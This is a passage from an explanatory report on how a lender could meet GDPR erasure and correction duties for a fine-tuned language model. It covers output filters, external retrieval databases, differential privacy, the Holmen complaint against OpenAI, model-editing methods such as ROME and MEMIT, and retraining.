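Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that filters don't technically erase anything. They see little role for filters except in emergencies, because people have found ways around them. The German authorities take a similar view, and even the CNIL describes filters as leaving the data in the model. Although filtering is not erasure, a good filter may persuade a regulator to tolerate incomplete erasure.

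The lender also can't enforce a filter once the weights leave its control. If it gave its adapter to another bank, that bank could run it without the filter. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, contrast shared weights, which nobody can withdraw, with a query service, whose provider can tighten the controls or shut it down. Even then, the provider can't take back answers the service has already given, and an attacker can get around a query limit by spreading queries over many accounts.

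### Keeping the records outside the model

The lender could fine-tune its model only on how to write replies and keep the customer files in a separate database. Software would then add the right file to each prompt. Once the lender deletes a file, later replies can't draw on it. The CNIL considers it technically possible for people to exercise their data rights over such a database, and expects whoever added the database to handle the requests.

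The lender would lose little by moving facts out of the weights, because fine-tuning is an unreliable way to store them. The experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender's model could hardly quote a balance correctly from memory after seeing it in only one example. In 2023, Oded Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval was consistently better than fine-tuning at giving models new facts.

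Retrieval does worse when the search returns the wrong passage or when a task depends on patterns across thousands of records. It is much better suited to answering one customer's email than to detecting fraud, which requires learning from many customers' payments.

The training examples for style must not contain expiring data either. The lender could redact its old files, but if redaction failed at the rate Walia and colleagues measured, about 4,000 of the 120,000 files would still contain something that should have been removed. That rate is a rough guide, since it includes mentions of race and leaves out account numbers. A safer option is to have staff write a few hundred replies to invented customers. That number of examples is within the range Microsoft recommends, and none of them would expire, though invented cases may leave out some of the unusual situations real customers get into.

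Copies can still survive outside the database. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *The User You Can't Delete* (2026), lists search indexes, cached retrieval results and old evaluation sets among the places where a deleted user's data remains. Many retrieval systems also store an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers representing its meaning, to find passages on similar subjects. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from an embedding, so the lender should delete embeddings along with the file, or avoid creating them by looking customers up by account number. Logs of prompts and replies will contain details from the file in plain text, so each entry should have a deletion date no later than the file's.

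### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect a model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ by one record. Under the definition in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a training method $M$ has this property if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

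This resembles the standard for certified unlearning, but it covers every record from the start, so the lender doesn't need to know which ones it will have to delete. Later calculations on the weights can't weaken the guarantee unless they use the training data again. Compressing the model therefore can't undo the protection, although it sometimes undid unlearning.

The usual method changes the ordinary training step. For each file $i$ in a batch of $B$, the software calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ and shrinks it if it is longer than a limit $C$, so that no file can move the weights too far. It then adds random noise to the total:

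$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\sigma C z\right)$$

Here $z$ is a fresh set of random numbers, one for each weight, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ and stronger protection.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular person's file was in the training set. If we ignore $\delta$, studying the model could raise that estimate to at most 23% when $\varepsilon$ is 1. When $\varepsilon$ is 5, the limit is 94%, so the guarantee alone rules out very little.

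### One record or one person

A customer with three closed accounts may have three files in the training set. To compare the model with one trained on none of them, remove the files one at a time, and let $D_j$ be the training set after $j$ removals. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so with $\delta$ at zero,

$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\le\dots\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]$$

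For $k$ records from one person, the bound weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, three records raise the bound to 6, and the factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ rises from about 7 to about 403.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its $\varepsilon$ is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each person. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. For a sequence that appeared seven times, the bound on $\varepsilon$ would be 14, so including that sequence could change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to about 1.2 million.

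The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published as a draft in July, propose comparing a result with one produced without any of a person's data. A guarantee that covers only single records is therefore too weak if a person has several. The lender could train on only one file per customer, or limit the combined gradient of each customer's files. Joint account holders would need extra care, because each may appear in the other's file.

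### What private training costs

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained adapters for four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between one and 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text that came before each address or number. After ordinary training, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64.4% of those that had appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that had appeared 20 times. After private training ($\varepsilon = 5$), none of the models reproduced any in 9,600 attempts.

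For an address that appeared 50 times, $k\varepsilon$ is 250, which guarantees practically nothing, so the protection in these tests was far better than the formal bound. The noise was essential, because when the researchers only limited the gradients, Llama reproduced every address and number that appeared 50 times in its training data.

The table shows the models' accuracy at sorting news by topic and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The second task has three possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

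| Model | News, ordinary | News, private | Sentences, ordinary | Sentences, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Better settings might recover some of this loss. Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 examples throughout to keep the comparison fair. Google's developers, however, say good private training requires large batches, and they used about 518,000 sequences per batch.

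Training a whole model privately also reduces its performance. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. Its developers judged it roughly as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. But they detected no memorisation in a sample of about a million training passages, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

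### Could a private model count as anonymous?

If the lender's model counted as anonymous, the lender would still have to destroy the 2020 files when they expired, but it would not have to change the model.

The EDPB draft leaves room for private training because it doesn't treat general patterns as personal data. In one example, a bank uses old loan records to predict that a new applicant is likely to default, and the old dataset could still be anonymous. Differential privacy allows this kind of inference while limiting what anyone can learn from one person's file. The limit covers people with unusual histories as well as typical ones, as the anonymity test requires. A better attack can't break it, as long as the software applied the method correctly.

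The anonymity test applies to each person separately, so the yearly expiry doesn't multiply $\varepsilon$ by 20,000. The multiplication applies only if the lender claims that its model is nearly the same as one trained without the whole year's files.

It is harder to decide how small $\varepsilon$ must be. The draft doesn't mention differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value. According to *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025), the inventors of differential privacy consider values up to 1 safe, but any value above zero leaves some risk, and versions with a $\delta$ still need testing afterwards.

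An $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less per person, backed by good test results, seems defensible. At 5 or 8, the lender would in effect be relying on the tests. Noor and colleagues saw little difference between 3, 5 and 8 in their attacks, which may mean the true leakage was well below the bound or the attacks were too weak to find it. Brännvall and colleagues treat the formal guarantee as an upper limit on leakage and a validated attack as a lower limit. The gap between the two limits is very wide when $\varepsilon$ is 5.

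### Which duties the lender could meet

| Approach | 20,000 files expiring each year | One customer's erasure request |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Does not meet the duty, because the data stays in the weights | Can protect the customer until retraining, or instead of it if a regulator accepts that retraining is disproportionate |
| External database, with invented examples for fine-tuning | Meets the duty if the lender also deletes embeddings, logs and other copies | Meets the duty in the same way |
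| Private training on real files | Meets the duty for the weights only if the model counts as anonymous | The same; otherwise it reduces the risk but the duty remains |

The external database suits the lender best. The lender's model already receives the current customer's details in the prompt, so the lender has little reason to train it on anyone's history. A filter that compares replies with the prompt would be a useful backup. Private training makes more sense for a fraud detector, which has to learn from real payments. But the lender can adopt private training or invented examples only before it trains a model, so it would still need to replace the adapter it trained on real files in January 2026.

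## Correcting a wrong record after training

Suppose a lender fine-tunes a model on a customer's file that records a default that never happened. The lender corrects the file in March 2026, two months after training, but the model was trained on the old version. The false default has to stop appearing, and the true payment history has to appear, wherever someone relies on the file. If the lender only removes the default from the model, an employee using the model still can't find out that the customer always paid on time.

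### Where a false statement comes from

If the model repeats a false default from the customer's own file, the training record was wrong. Article 16 of the GDPR requires the lender to correct the file and, if the model's weights contain the entry, to correct it there too. The error may also be in a label added for training, such as "high risk". The CNIL gives wrong annotations as an example of what people may want corrected in a training set.

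A record can also be correct at the time of training and go out of date afterwards. Suppose another customer owed €600 in January 2026 and repaid it in March. The January entry is still accurate as history, but "this customer owes €600" is now false. Article 5(1)(d) requires data to be kept up to date only "where necessary", so the lender may keep the dated entry but must stop the model from presenting the old balance as current. This is difficult because the weights have no date field to update.

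The model may also invent a default that is in nobody's file. There is then no record to correct, but the duty of accuracy still applies to the statement. In May 2024, an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT found that warning users helps but is "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The law firm William Fry says the taskforce accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train a model, not to provide accurate information, but was concerned that users might take the output as fact. The controller therefore has to take reasonable steps to stop the false output, and correcting the training data won't do that if the data was never wrong.

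### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed on his behalf, the reply described him as a father "convicted of murdering his two sons", aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also described an attempt to kill a third son and a 21-year prison sentence, Norway's maximum. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does have three sons, Trondheim is his home town, and the age gap between the boys in the reply was close to the real one.

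Holmen contacted OpenAI and received a "template-answer", according to the complaint. On 20 March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine. OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

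ChatGPT stopped giving the false answer about Holmen because it began searching the web when users asked who someone was. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the incorrect data may still be in the system, and that Holmen can't be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. There is no direct evidence that the data remains. The invented murders were probably never in the training data, so there may have been nothing to erase from the weights. But the conversation is a stored record, and OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations for training by default. If it trained on this one, the false answer would have become part of the training data.

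Fine-tuning a model to describe a private person correctly also puts more of that person's data into the weights. For someone like Holmen, an answer that the model has no information would arguably be better than an accurate biography.

The complaint argued that Norway should decide the case because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real control over the model. Ireland's DPC became the lead authority anyway. The case log kept by noyb still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing, with no new entry since June 2025.

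### What OpenAI does when someone reports an error

An earlier complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI could block data in responses to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything about them. This case also went to Ireland, where it reached a complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending late that year, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

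OpenAI has since developed a way to block one detail about a public figure and leave the rest. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), a report by four Canadian regulators, describes the current procedure. OpenAI checks that the information belongs to the person asking and that the model produces it. If the information is wrong, OpenAI may try to fine-tune the model. If that isn't possible, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist, which stops the false statement but doesn't provide the correct information. OpenAI can also prompt ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about that person, so the answer draws on a current source.

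The regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated about them. For example, the company did nothing when it couldn't link the information to the person asking. The federal commissioner accepted the newer measures as adequate, on the understanding that OpenAI would keep working on cases it can't yet correct. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy, because Quebec's law requires accurate data only when someone uses the data to make a decision about a person.

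The lender can easily verify its customers, but it has to use the corrected account file as the source because no public web page records that a private individual never defaulted.

### How model editing works

Model editing is meant to replace one fact in a model's weights without retraining. The standard approach is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022.

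ROME first looks for the layers that carry the fact. It gives the model a prompt that produces the false default, then adds noise to the numbers representing the customer's name until the answer disappears. Next, it restores the original activations one place at a time, and counts a layer as helping to supply the fact if restoring its activations brings the answer back. In the models Meng and colleagues studied, these were mostly middle layers, at the last token of the name. But in 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer identified this way was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit.

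The next step treats a weight matrix $W$ in the chosen layer as a lookup table. A vector $q$ stands for the customer, and $Wq$ is what the layer returns. The software searches for a vector $v$ that would make the model give the corrected answer, then changes the matrix to

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\frac{(v-Wq)\,q^{\top}C^{-1}}{q^{\top}C^{-1}q}$$

Multiplying $W_{\text{new}}$ by $q$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ summarises the vectors that ordinary text produces at that layer, and it steers the change away from them. If another customer has the vector $p$, the output for that customer moves by a fraction

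$$s=\frac{q^{\top}C^{-1}p}{q^{\top}C^{-1}q}$$

of the change made for the first. At $s=0.3$, the second customer gets 30% of a correction meant for someone else. Because $q$ comes from the end of the name, customers who share a surname may be at particular risk. Meng and colleagues calculated $C$ from Wikipedia, which would do little to protect the lender's other customers, so the lender should use its own files.

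The change is one column multiplied by one row, so it has the same form as an adapter with $r=1$. The lender could store it separately and remove it later. The lender would have to remove it because a correction about a named customer is personal data, with the same 2029 deletion date as the file.

The last step is to test the edit. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) describes the three usual tests, which check the model's responses to the edited question, to paraphrases of it and to questions about unrelated facts. Many researchers also test facts that follow from the edit.

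| Test | Question to the lender's model | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question | When did this customer default? | Never |
| Paraphrase | Has this customer ever failed to repay as agreed? | No |
| Fact that follows | How many of this customer's accounts ended in default? | None |
| Unrelated fact | When did another customer default? | The same as before the edit |

The correct answer here is that the event did not happen. Editing benchmarks mostly test replacing one value with another, such as one employer with another, so their results may be a poor guide to this case.

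### How well edits hold

In late 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers of the model, and used it to make 10,000 edits at once to GPT-J. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, even if the model would have written something else. By that measure, the edits succeeded on about 99% of edited questions and 89% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable than the new one about 74% of the time, compared with 84% before the edits.

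*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) used a more realistic test, in which the model wrote the whole answer itself. Earlier tests had supplied the correct preceding words at each step, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. With a single edit, average success on the edited question was 38.5%, against about 96% in earlier reports. When the researchers made edits one after another to the same model, all methods but one averaged 9.3%. The exception, a form of ordinary fine-tuning, reached 40.5%.

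Repeated edits interfere with one another, much more with some methods than with others. In *UniEdit* (2025), ROME's performance declined most as edits accumulated. AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that should leave existing knowledge intact, declined less. The most stable methods, GRACE and SERAC, retrieve relevant edits when a question arrives. GRACE's performance hardly declined, but on paraphrases it did little better than the unedited model. SERAC, which trains its retrieval on examples of edits, remained stable and also handled paraphrases well.

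A model can pass the usual tests of an edit and still be badly damaged. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to each of five combinations of model and editing method. Three then scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a general knowledge test, although their success on the edited facts stayed at 100% and unrelated answers looked unaffected. The MEMIT method did much less harm, lowering one model's MMLU score from 62.75% to 60.5%. The lender could pass 1,000 edits by correcting records for just 1% of its 120,000 customers, which would take 1,200 edits.

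Model editing methods have long been poor at updating facts that follow from an edit. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that these methods failed to change related facts consistently, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports progress with a method that teaches each new fact through a story and trains the model to reason from it. Over five batches of edits, performance on earlier batches fell only modestly, and the model handled facts that followed from the edits better than with competing methods. But to use this method, the lender would have to write stories about a real customer's finances and train the model on them.

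An edited model may also retain the old value. Vaidehi Patil and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attacks could recover supposedly deleted facts from edited models 38% of the time. Newer editing methods may resist such attacks better, but a model that gives the new answer may still contain the old one.

Editing is also a poor fit for the lender's customer. If the adapter barely stored the default, ROME would have little to locate, and a successful edit would make the model much better at recalling this customer's payment history. A lender with a deletion date in 2029 should want the model to recall less of that history.

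### Retraining on the corrected file

Retraining replaces the model with one that was not trained on the false entry, provided the lender has corrected every copy. Grasshoff and colleagues describe retraining as widely considered the most compliant route for both correction and erasure. They also mention a cheaper alternative, unlearning the old record and then training on the new one, but this has the same problems of proof as unlearning alone.

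Correcting the account database is not enough to correct the training set. Each training example pairs the customer's details with a reply from staff, and an employee who believed the false default may have written "we note your missed payment". If the lender regenerates its examples from the corrected database, that error will remain in the reply. The lender should rewrite the reply for training or leave the example out, though it may have reason to keep the original email in the correspondence file as an accurate record of what the employee wrote.

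Retraining removes the old value far more reliably than it teaches the new one, because a single corrected record would hardly teach the model the true history. Leaving that record out of the retraining data therefore does not make the model less accurate.

### Supplying the correction in the prompt

The lender's prompts already include the current account details, so correcting the file puts the true history into every new prompt, including those for questions about facts that follow from that history. This also handles the repaid €600, because each reply uses that day's balance. Supplying information in this way also reduces the number of facts the model invents. According to the Canadian report, OpenAI's tests of a since-superseded GPT-5 model found an error rate in biographies of notable people of 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it.

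The model may still follow its training instead of the prompt. This is less likely for a loan default it barely stored than for a fact it saw thousands of times, but the lender should test for it, ideally before overwriting the false entry. Editing the model could make the problem worse. Anand measured how strongly models favoured a remembered answer over one in a supplied passage. After 1,000 edits using a cautiously tuned adapter, the MMLU score hadn't changed, but the variation in that preference across unedited facts had shrunk by 36%. The model had become less able to distinguish when it should rely on the passage.

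Correcting the prompt does not change the model's weights. If the weights still contain the false record of a default, the lender is still storing inaccurate data, and noyb argues that the GDPR applies to internal data as much as to data a company shares. The corrected prompt and an output filter can protect the customer until the next retraining removes the entry.

### Adding a statement

A supplementary statement under Article 16 is for incomplete data. Suppose a customer missed a payment in 2022 only because the lender's payment system had failed. The record of the missed payment is accurate but misleading, and adding a sentence explaining the failure would fix that.

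A database keeps a borrower's explanation attached to the record of a missed payment, but a model trained on both might reproduce the missed payment without the explanation, because its weights have no entry to attach it to. The lender can include both in the prompt and have its filter block any reply that mentions only one.

A statement is not enough for the customer who never defaulted, because the entry is false rather than incomplete. A note that the customer disputes the entry is useful while the lender investigates. Once the lender knows the default never happened, it must remove the entry.
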